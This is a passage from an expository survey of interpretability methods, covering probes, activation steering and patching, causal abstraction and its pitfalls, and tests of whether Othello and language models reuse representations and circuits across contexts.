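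Relations between words are harder to interpret. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that linear probes distinguish relations such as synonymy and antonymy better in larger models. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of directions in a model's activations that encode which entity and which type of relation a fact in a text belongs to, with entities and relation types numbered by order of appearance.

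However, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) found that one can largely predict whether a relation is linearly decodable without mentioning the relation to the model. For relations that a linear map captures well, a neutral prompt that names only the subject already puts the model's answer near the top of its predictions. The paper tentatively explains this by suggesting that decoding depends on how readily the subject evokes the answer. The same could apply to causal relations. A probe that gets from "rain" to "wet street" may have found a strong association between the two, even if the model doesn't represent one as causing the other.

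### Readable but possibly unused

A probe that passes every control shows only that the network encodes the information. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where Othello-GPT's whole board first became readable with the layer where its predicted moves were first all legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the board became readable, and this happened more often towards the end. The network may use a simpler method late in the game, perhaps based on which squares are empty, although editing its encoding of the board still changed the moves it predicted then.

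Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of the network. Even a version with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the full-sized network, where they were 91% accurate. But changing the board that these one-layer networks represented did not change their next moves to match.

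## Editing the representation to see whether the network uses it

To test whether a network uses the information a probe can read from its activations, a researcher edits the activations partway through a run to change that information, then checks whether the network's output is what the changed information should produce.

### Erasing, steering and swapping

Erasure removes a piece of information and measures what the network gets wrong without it. Suppose a linear probe detects rain along a direction d, scaled to length one. The researcher works out how far the activation vector h extends in that direction and subtracts that part:

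h′ = h − (h · d)d

The probe now gives the same output for every input. A new probe may still detect rain along another direction, so the researcher trains one on what is left and removes its direction too. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the network's predictions with those it makes after removing the same number of random directions instead. A large difference suggests that the network used the rain directions, although these may also have carried other information. If there is no difference, the network may not use the information, or it may also encode it nonlinearly.

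Steering gives the information a new value instead of deleting it. The simplest version adds a multiple of the probe's direction:

h′ = h + αd

If α is positive, a network that uses this direction should assign a higher probability to umbrellas, as it would on a rainy day. This prediction is more specific than a loss of accuracy. But a small α may have no effect, and a large one may disrupt the network's other behavior too, so researchers usually try a range of values.

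In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, copies some of the source run's activations into the same place in the base run, and lets the base run finish.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores this partial sum at a certain location, and then adds the third. Let the base be 2 + 3 + 4 and the source 6 + 1 + 5. In the source run, the location should hold 7. After the swap, the network should add 7 to the base's third number and answer 11, which is the right answer to neither problem. Other hypotheses predict other answers:

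| What the location stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| First number only | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Final total | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

The choice of numbers matters because, if the source were 6 + 1 + 8, an answer of 11 would fit both partial sums. Researchers therefore use many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output after a swap matches the hypothesised algorithm's output after the same swap.

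### Matching a network to an algorithm

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition in roughly this form:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

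Here τ maps the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables, and ω maps each intervention on the network to an intervention on the algorithm.

A small hand-built network illustrates the method. It receives two pairs of items and decides whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. Two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both zero exactly when the first two items match. Together, these units store whether the first pair matches. Copying their values from another input replaces that result and leaves the result for the second pair unchanged, just as it would in the algorithm.

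Training seldom produces such a tidy arrangement. A variable is usually spread over many units that also carry other information, so copying whole units would transfer too much. Distributed alignment search looks for the variable along arbitrary directions instead. The researcher chooses how many directions to look for and puts them in the columns of a matrix P. Each swap then changes the base activations only along those directions:

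h′ = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Training adjusts P to bring the network's output after each swap as close as possible to the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for the pairs task found directions that matched the algorithm, but no groups of units that did.

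### Changing the world instead of the network

A readable variable may be easy to edit in one network but impossible in another. Brodjian and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data. They used the same eight-layer, roughly 25-million-parameter transformer for every world, and varied the world's rules or what the network could observe. Every network predicted almost as well as its world allowed, so poor prediction can't explain the differences they found.

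Their Othello variants change where a player may place a disc, whether trapped discs flip, or both. Under the "adjacent" rule, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. When the standard placement rule applies but discs never flip, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. To make an edit, the researchers flipped one disc in the simulator after 20 moves and worked out which moves would then be legal.

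In Rayworld, two discs move at constant velocity across a flat area without colliding. An observer sends out 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the nearest disc it hits, or zero if it hits nothing. At each time step, the network receives only these 128 brightness values and predicts the values for the next step. It never observes depth directly, but a nearer disc covers more rays. An edit moves one disc to a random place and leaves both velocities unchanged.

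The researchers compared three ways of writing the edited state into the network:

- Linear steering (they call it pseudoinverse injection) makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to the target: z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z)). Here z is the original activation vector, f is the probe, W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of its weights, and s* is the target state. At α = 1, the probe reads the target exactly.
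- Gradient steering takes 100 small steps that reduce a nonlinear probe's error on the target state, and does so again at each later layer.
- An inverse map is a small network trained in the opposite direction from a probe, to predict activations from the simulator's state. Its output replaces the activations at one layer: z* = g(s*).

None of these methods trains on the outputs that the edits should produce. Distributed alignment search does, which makes its successes harder to interpret.

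Two scores measure the result. The Edit Index considers only the part of the output that the edit should change, such as the squares that become legal or illegal:

Edit Index = (d_original − d_edited) / (d_original + d_edited)

The two distances run from the network's prediction to the correct output for the original world and to the correct output for the edited world. A score of −1 means that the prediction still matches the original, and +1 means that it matches the edited world. Edit Fidelity covers the whole output, to catch edits that achieve their aim but spoil everything else:

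Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error after the edit / error without the edit)

Both errors are relative to the edited world. A score of 0 means the edit was no better than doing nothing, and 1 is perfect. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its Edit Index is at least +0.4 and its Edit Fidelity is at least 0.25.

This table compares each method's Edit Index with how well linear probes could read the state. A probe score of 0 is no better than a trivial guess, and 1 is perfect.

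| World | Probe on raw input | Probe on network | Linear steering | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent, with flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.31 | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
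| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.33 | 0.89 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

The fixed checkerboard was the hardest board to edit, although probes read it perfectly. A probe can infer each disc's colour from its square, so it scores 1.00 even on an untrained network. The trained network does not need to represent colour separately, because the causal states, the smallest summary that predicts the game, leave colour out. Its training data also contained no games in which a square held a disc of the other colour.

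The result for adjacent placement without flips is more surprising, because legal moves there do depend on colour. The editing method was part of the reason. Two probe-based methods and an inverse map fitted to all positions failed to edit the network, but an inverse map fitted only to positions after 20 moves reached +0.86, although it failed whenever the other player was about to move. No real game could produce the edited boards, but that alone doesn't explain the failures. Many of the edited boards in standard Othello are also impossible, and the three methods that failed here did about as well on those as on possible ones.

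The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In standard Othello, the inverse map succeeded only after the fourth and fifth layers. When the researchers stopped each position from attending to earlier moves, starting at the seventh layer, the network's prediction error rose by only 0.013 nats (a unit of prediction loss), but starting at the fifth layer or earlier raised it by more than 0.258 nats. The network therefore seems to assemble the board in its early layers and use it to work out the legal moves in later ones. An experimenter who edited only the second or seventh layer might wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the board.

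### Positions that control a picture

In Rayworld, linear steering could make the probe read the disc's new position exactly while barely changing the predicted frame. The inverse map, given the same positions, did change the frame as intended. Brodjian and colleagues have a plausible explanation. They passed activations from the middle of the network straight to its output layer and found a rough version of the next frame by the third layer and most of it by the fifth. The network seems to shift the recent frames and gradually refine a picture of the next one, without first working out where the discs are in two dimensions. The inverse map worked because it had learned which partial picture goes with which positions and wrote that picture into the activations.

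The map's success shows that we can control the network from outside using positions, which is useful for running it as a simulator, but it isn't good evidence that the network represents positions. Memorised examples don't explain the success, because averaging the activations from the ten most similar training examples scored only +0.33, compared with +0.59 for the map.

Making the discs' positions easier to decode did not make steering work. When the discs were shaded so that every small movement changed the brightness, the linear probe's score rose to 0.96, but linear steering scored −0.09. Coarser labels helped more. When the probes predicted which group of same-looking positions the discs were in, and the observer had only five rays, linear steering reached +0.51 and gradient steering +0.60. These probes may have worked better because their labels were closer to what the network represents.

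Brodjian and colleagues then tried to make the network represent more of the world. Two histories that predict the same view from one fixed viewpoint may predict different views from another, so a network that isn't given the next viewpoint in advance has to distinguish them. The researchers changed the viewpoint at every frame and gave the network the next viewpoint only after it had processed the current frame. It then had to predict the next frame using only the activations it had already computed for the current one. With eight rays, the Edit Index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for linear steering and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering, enough for both to count as successes. With 128 rays, the scores rose only to +0.20 and +0.14.

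Further comparisons support their explanation. When the network could look back at all the earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint, the scores fell to −0.79 and −0.61. Showing it five fixed viewpoints at once did not make steering work either. Varied data alone therefore weren't enough, and the network also had to fix its state before receiving the viewpoint that determined what it would predict.

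All these scores concern a single prediction. In Rayworld, the effect of one successful edit (+0.61) had almost vanished a step later (−0.63), because the transformer reread the earlier frames, which still showed the disc on its old path. A recurrent network can avoid this problem because it carries its state forward. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained one on two colliding objects. A single edit along four directions in its 192-number state changed an object's velocity, and the network continued the new trajectory for 12 steps without correction. However, its training data included trajectories with such changes, and edits to position failed the study's controls. The study is therefore limited evidence that the network can generally continue from an edited state.

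### Why steering can fail in a language model

Language models add a difficulty, because the effect of an edit depends on the text around it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts, such as trust and geographic locations, in four open models. For a small edit along a direction v, they approximate the change in the probability of words that express a concept as a product:

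σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Jv is the change the edit makes to the model's score for each token, and r marks the tokens that express the concept. The standard deviations (σ) and the correlation give more weight to tokens that are already likely.

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the output responds to movement along v. Shafran and Geva found that this sensitivity was concentrated in a few dozen directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and that the directions varied with the context. Responsiveness, σ(r), is low when the concept's words are very unlikely in that context, so an edit that promotes "rain" will do little where the next word has to be a number. Alignment, the correlation, measures whether the edit favours the concept's words over others. The edit's effect fell by 84% when capacity was low and by 95% when responsiveness was low. When alignment was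 poor, an edit could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

A failed steering experiment might reflect a badly chosen direction or an unsuitable sentence. Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to high-capacity directions, which improved typical steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced concept detection accuracy by only 3%. This helps with controlling a model but weakens the test of whether the model uses the concept, because editing along a direction chosen for the output's sensitivity to it may change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction for the concept.

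### When any algorithm fits any network

The most serious objection to causal abstraction comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search usually looks for variables along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps between activations and variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on these maps, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

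- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps between real inputs, the kind researchers use in practice. It holds because a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. In the addition example, suppose the activations at the chosen location identify the whole input. After a swap, the map could compute that the answer should be 11 and supply whatever activations make the network output 11, even if the network had never computed a partial sum.

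The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues had networks compare two pairs of items. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer of the trained network, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer represented the variables in a simple form. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network.

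They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, whom the model has to name as "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses the stored order of the names to choose the answer. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex maps matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training. With linear maps, the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

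This trend is a practical reason to use linear maps, but it doesn't show that networks represent everything linearly. Researchers may miss a real variable if they allow only linear maps, but they can find one that isn't there if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm prescribes. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the map. If a child has learned a general method for comparing pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, the same method should work for a pair of arrows. A map that merely fits the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

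Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. The maps can also be hard to learn. For an algorithm that copies the first item, accuracy stayed around 50%, probably because the maps were too small. The reply gives a convincing reason to reject maps that memorise their examples, but it doesn't settle which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to vary with the system and the task.

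*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the reply harder to apply, because it shows that linear maps can also find variables the network doesn't use. The researchers invented a grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. The map had joined two unrelated directions in the activations, one that distinguished the genders and one that controlled the verb.

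The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers such as 27 and 64 by storing whether the ones digits produce a carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map that seemed to locate this variable. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the hypothesis predicts. But when they erased the two directions involved, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Nearly half of these sums involve a carry, so a model that depended on these directions should have done much worse. The small drop is strong evidence against the hypothesis, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

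These maps were slightly more flexible than the rotations that distributed alignment search normally uses, and rotations alone did not work nearly as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can have the same problem under stricter conditions. Their maps also worked on held-out test examples, so testing them on a few new sentences or sums of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. The generalisation that Geiger and colleagues ask for has to extend to unfamiliar material.

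### Other edits that succeed for the wrong reason

An edit can also work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units. Suppose h₁ and h₃ both copy the input, h₂ is zero for every input, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ has no connection to the output. An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

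With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ adds 2 to each of those units. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's answer. The swap doesn't change h₃, the only unit that normally carries the input to the output. Instead, it picks up the difference between the inputs from h₁ and changes the output by activating h₂, which is normally dormant.

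Researchers dispute how much this matters in real networks. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Wu and others replied that a genuine representation may lie at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore. An edit could then include an ignored part and still act on the real variable. That seems right, so finding an ignored part isn't enough to dismiss an edit.

The way researchers train an edit can also exaggerate its effect. On a benchmark called CausalGym, directions found by distributed alignment search typically score two to three times as high as a swap of the whole activation vector, even though the vector includes those directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. For small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the vector add up to the effect of swapping all of it. In one small model reading film reviews, swapping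 only a learned direction in the final activations changed the preference for "terrible" over "great" three times as much as swapping everything did. The rest of the activations must therefore have shifted the preference in the opposite direction by about twice the effect of the full swap.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to a training objective that keeps rewarding larger changes. When they trained the search to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the variable.

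Edits can also produce activations that the network would never compute for any input. Suppose the natural activations for some category fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside it, but swapping the second point's second coordinate into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, about 1.27 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) proves that in simple cases like this, enough swaps are certain to produce a point outside the natural region. The later layers may then respond in ways that reveal little about how they handle ordinary inputs.

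Finally, an edit may change more than its target. If steering towards rain also makes a model write in the past tense, a change in its next word could come from either. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a trade-off in which more powerful edits may change the target more fully but also do more of this collateral damage. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both sides. Completeness, C, is how fully the edit gives the target property its intended value, and selectivity, S, is how little it changes other properties. They combine the two into a single score:

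Reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of zero, so its reliability is zero. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these measures to edits in Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and uses separate probes to check what each edit changed. Because the measures rely on probes, a high score shows only that the edit changed the intended information. The researcher still has to test whether the output changed as it should.

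### Controls

Each of these problems has a control that would expose it, at least in many cases:

| Possible problem | Control | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The map does the computation | Fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, and test the original on unfamiliar material | It fails on the untrained network but works on the unfamiliar material |
| The map joins unrelated directions | Erase the directions it found | The task suffers much more than after erasing random directions |
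| The edit uses a dormant pathway | Remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and repeat the swap | The effect stays about the same |
| Training inflates the effect | Swap the whole activation vector at the same place | The learned edit has no larger effect |
| The activations are abnormal | Measure their distance from ordinary activations | They fall within the usual range |
| The edit does collateral damage | Check other properties and the rest of the output | Little else changes |

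In the three-unit network, removing the ignored part leaves only h₂. Swapping h₂ has no effect because it is zero for every input, which reveals the illusion.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags an edited activation as abnormal if its distance from the average is more than 2, after allowing for the normal spread in each direction. It treats a flagged edit as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and as probably spurious otherwise. But even an unedited vector with hundreds of numbers will usually be much farther than 2 from the average, so it is safer to set the limit from unedited activations. A large effect could also come from a variable the network really uses, so a flag is a reason to investigate further.

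Predicting several consequences of one edit also helps. A spurious direction might change one word correctly by chance, but it is less likely to correctly change the network's predictions for both a hidden cause and its other effect.

Failed edits also need a control. In Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues ran the network on the full history of the edited world and copied the resulting activations into the original run. This edit scored +0.91, so the network could respond almost perfectly to an edit at a single layer. Linear steering must have failed there because of what it wrote into the activations.

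## Testing whether one representation serves several contexts

An edit that passes these controls shows that the network uses a representation in the context where the researcher found it. To test whether the network reuses it elsewhere, the researcher applies the same edit in a second context without refitting it. They compare the result with no edit and with an edit fitted in the second context, which shows how well the transferred edit could have done. If the transferred edit works about as well as the one fitted there, the network probably uses the same representation in both contexts. Researchers can transfer a probe in the same way, but a successful transfer shows only that the network encodes the information in the same format in both contexts.

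### One game in two languages

In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) ran this test on Othello games written in artificial languages. In the simplest case, each language has its own token for every square, so the same game can be written in any language without changing the board states. They trained eight-layer transformers on 20 million games, picking a language at random for each game, and then fitted nonlinear probes to predict the board state from the model's activations on games in one language.

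When two languages had no tokens in common, a probe fitted on one got 53% of squares right in the other, compared with about 96% in its own. A probe fitted before the first layer, where the activations reflect only the latest move and its place in the sequence, got 54% in its own language, so the transferred probe recovered very little about the board. Hua and colleagues then added "anchor tokens", which stood for the same moves in both languages. The transferred probe reached 82% with one anchor token and 97% with two. When one of the languages split its moves into several tokens, reaching 97% took four anchor tokens.

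They also used the probes to edit the board. The figures are the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves, and with no edit the figure is 2.68:

| Probe used for the edit | Network where probes don't transfer | Network where probes transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on the same language | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Fitted on the other language | 2.75 | 0.20 |

This is good evidence of reuse in the second network, because the same method gave a clear negative result in the first. But one pair of contexts may not be representative. In a network trained on 20 languages without anchors, the languages formed clusters, and probes transferred well within clusters but poorly between them.

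A shared representation did not guarantee that later learning in one language would carry over to the other. Hua and colleagues trained networks on games that all started with the same three moves, then continued training on unrestricted games in one language. The networks improved in that language but got worse in the other, even when probes transferred well between the two. The improvement carried over only when the networks read both languages but predicted moves in one common language. A plausible explanation is that the extra training mostly changed how the network turned a board into one language's tokens, a step the two languages did not share.

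### Allowing for a rotation

Two representations can have the same structure even if transfer between them fails, because they may lie along different directions, like two copies of a map printed at different angles. Procrustes alignment checks for this by finding the rotation that best superimposes one set of vectors on the other.

Let the rows of matrix A be the probe directions from one context, and the rows of B the corresponding directions from the other. The method looks for the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings AR as close as possible to B. If the singular value decomposition of AᵀB is UΣVᵀ, the answer is

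R = UVᵀ

R can't stretch anything, so it preserves the angles between directions in each set. The researcher then measures the cosine similarity of each matched pair, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The result needs a random baseline because a rotation can make unrelated vectors look similar. Suppose one context has directions at 0° and 30°, and the other has directions at 100° and 130°. The matched pairs have a cosine similarity of −0.17 at first, and a rotation of 100° raises it to 1. But if the second context's directions were at 100° and 190°, making them 90° apart instead of 30°, the best rotation would still raise the similarity to 0.87.

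The problem is worse in a large network. Probes for an Othello board give 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. In a residual stream with 512 dimensions, these directions contain 98,304 numbers, fewer than the 130,816 adjustable parameters of a rotation. Researchers therefore shuffle the vectors, align them in the same way, and measure how far the real score exceeds the shuffled one.

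### Othello with different rules

Chawla and colleagues used this method to compare several variants of Othello within one network. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. DelFlank has a different starting position, lets players place a disc next to any of their own, and removes trapped discs from the board. Iago keeps the rules of classic Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square. Each network was an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games from each of two variants, and all predicted almost perfectly.

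| Pair of games | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Up to 0.05 higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.03 | 0.68 |

For Iago, the two sets of directions looked unrelated before the rotation, but after it they matched far better than the shuffled ones. The network had therefore learned the same arrangement of squares and labels for both games, although the tokens gave no direct clue that the games were related. Where transfer failed in mOthello, a similar match may have gone undetected, because Hua and colleagues did not try a rotation.

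However, a similarity of 0.98 after rotation doesn't show that one representation serves both games. Two networks trained separately on Othello might also match after a rotation, even though they share no weights. Comparing directions also can't show whether the network uses them.

Chawla and colleagues addressed the second problem by rotating the activations. They fitted a single rotation to paired activations from Classic and Iago, pooling all layers and positions. They then ran the network on new Classic games, applied the rotation at one layer, and ran the remaining layers on the result. The network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, whichever of the first seven layers they chose. Without the rotation it scored −2.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing. At the first layer, the rotation may do little more than translate the tokens. The later layers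 are more informative because the network has computed much of the board state by then, and the rotation has to translate that too.

For the games with different rules, the researchers transferred edits without rotation. They added a probe direction to the activations at all eight layers to change the contents of one square, then counted errors in the predicted legal moves. Probes from one game worked nearly as well in the other as that game's own probes, even for Classic and DelFlank.

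This is causal evidence of reuse, but the two games' directions need not be identical to produce it. If two directions of equal length have a similarity of 0.67, moving the activations along one also moves them about two thirds as far along the other. The researchers made large edits, multiplying each direction by five and repeating the edit at every layer, so a partial match may have been enough to produce the effect.

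### Openings that fit two games

Many openings are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, because the games flip different discs. The network can't know which game it is in, so the best prediction is a weighted average:

P(move) = P(Classic | opening) × P(move | Classic) + P(NoMidFlip | opening) × P(move | NoMidFlip)

A network that represented only one board could not make this prediction correctly. Chawla and colleagues found that the network they studied shared most of its representation between the two games and added differences where it needed them. The more often a square differed between the games, the more the network's directions for that square differed too, and by the last layer this relationship was very close (R² = 0.95).

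They then looked for the circuit, the group of components that work together on a task, that distinguishes the games. A probe gave each game a score, and the researchers switched off one component at a time to see how far the correct game's lead fell. The circuit had three stages:

1. The MLP in layer 4 (the step that transforms each position separately) wrote a signal about the squares where the two boards differed, and almost nothing about the others. Switching it off reduced the lead by 3.97.
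2. One attention head in layer 5 passed this signal on. Switching it off reduced the lead by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in that layer.
3. The MLP in layer 5 processed the signal further. Switching it off reduced the lead by 1.16.

To test whether this circuit controls the choice of rules, the researchers learned a steering direction for each component from one set of ambiguous openings and applied it to other ambiguous openings. They measured how much of the probability on moves legal in exactly one of the games went to moves legal in Classic. This share was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 with steering towards Classic, and 0.01 with steering towards NoMidFlip. As a control, they steered the second most important head in layer 5 along its own learned direction, and the share did not change.

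The control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary push in layer 5 would have had the same effect. The effect was uneven, though. Steering away from Classic almost eliminated its moves, while steering away from NoMidFlip left its moves with about a third of the probability. The circuit influences which rules the network applies, but other components may also contribute.

Switching off the circuit reduced the probability on legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, because most moves are legal in both games. A standard accuracy test would therefore have made the circuit look unimportant. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A test for reuse therefore needs inputs for which the correct answer differs between contexts, as well as inputs for which it is the same.

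DelFlank allows so many moves that its games soon stop looking like Classic ones. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 should still be legal in Classic after five moves, and only about 19 after ten. On longer openings that are legal in both games, the network represented mainly the Classic board, unlike in the previous comparison. At layer 5, accuracy was about 99% for the Classic probes but only about 67% for the DelFlank probes.

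Steering at layer 5 did not reverse this, but steering at layers 2 and 3 moved the predictions strongly towards DelFlank, especially early in the game. Steering at layer 2 also raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy from 67% to 77%. Committing to Classic was correct, because a long opening that is legal in both games is far more likely to come from Classic. Failing to keep a second interpretation is therefore not always a fault, which also matters for ambiguous sentences.

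Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and always mixed the games equally. How much a network shares between the games may well depend on that balance.

### Shared circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every rule a language model has learned, so they usually compare a few tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In the names task, Matthew and Robert are at school, Robert gives someone a ring, and the model has to name Matthew. In the colours task, the prompt describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads between prompts with different answers and traced the effects backwards from the model's prediction. Of the 32 heads that mattered for at least one task, 25 mattered for both. In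 both tasks, some heads detected a repeated word and others copied the answer from earlier in the prompt.

The model solved the names task every time but got only 49.6% of the colours right. In the names task, "inhibition heads" direct the copying heads away from the repeated name. These heads were also active in the colours task but didn't single out the wrong colours. The researchers then forced them to attend to the wrong colours, along with one other head that suppresses whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy on the colours task to 93.7%.

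The improvement alone isn't strong evidence of reuse, because the researchers' intervention supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The copying heads' response is stronger evidence: they then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from how they work in the names circuit. The model had a mechanism that could have helped with the colours task but did not activate it properly.

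Arithmetic shows a similar gap between having a circuit and using it. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 open models the same sums in digits and in words. For each format, they estimated which 1% of MLP units contributed most to the model's answer. They measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either:

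| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. But an overlap of 0.145 means that only about a quarter of each circuit's units are shared. Models with more overlap generally did better in English and Spanish. When a model barely engaged its digit circuit on a sum, it almost always answered wrongly, but it could also fail when it did engage the circuit. Most of this evidence is correlational, though swapping activations in the digit circuit's units confirmed that their causal involvement predicted which sums the models solved.

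*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared symbolic sums, computer code and word problems. It found that the three formats shared a small core of the most important neurons, while less important neurons were more specific to one format.

Two tasks may also share components only because their inputs look alike. To test for this, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes a control task that presents an equation but requires no calculation. Tasks may also share only the final step of producing an answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tested a set of attention heads from a symbolic task on one in ordinary language and found partial reuse. Both tasks required a yes or no answer, so the heads may have been shared because they help produce that answer rather than because they weigh evidence.

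### Moving a task to a new prompt

Another approach is to extract a task from one kind of prompt and insert it into another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They averaged each attention head's output over many such prompts, then inserted these averages into prompts with shuffled answers to find the heads that best restored the correct response. The sum of the average outputs of those heads is the task's function vector:

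v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ

The vector for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, used ten attention heads. Adding it to a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for the opposites task also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a word usually makes the speaker think of, it gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

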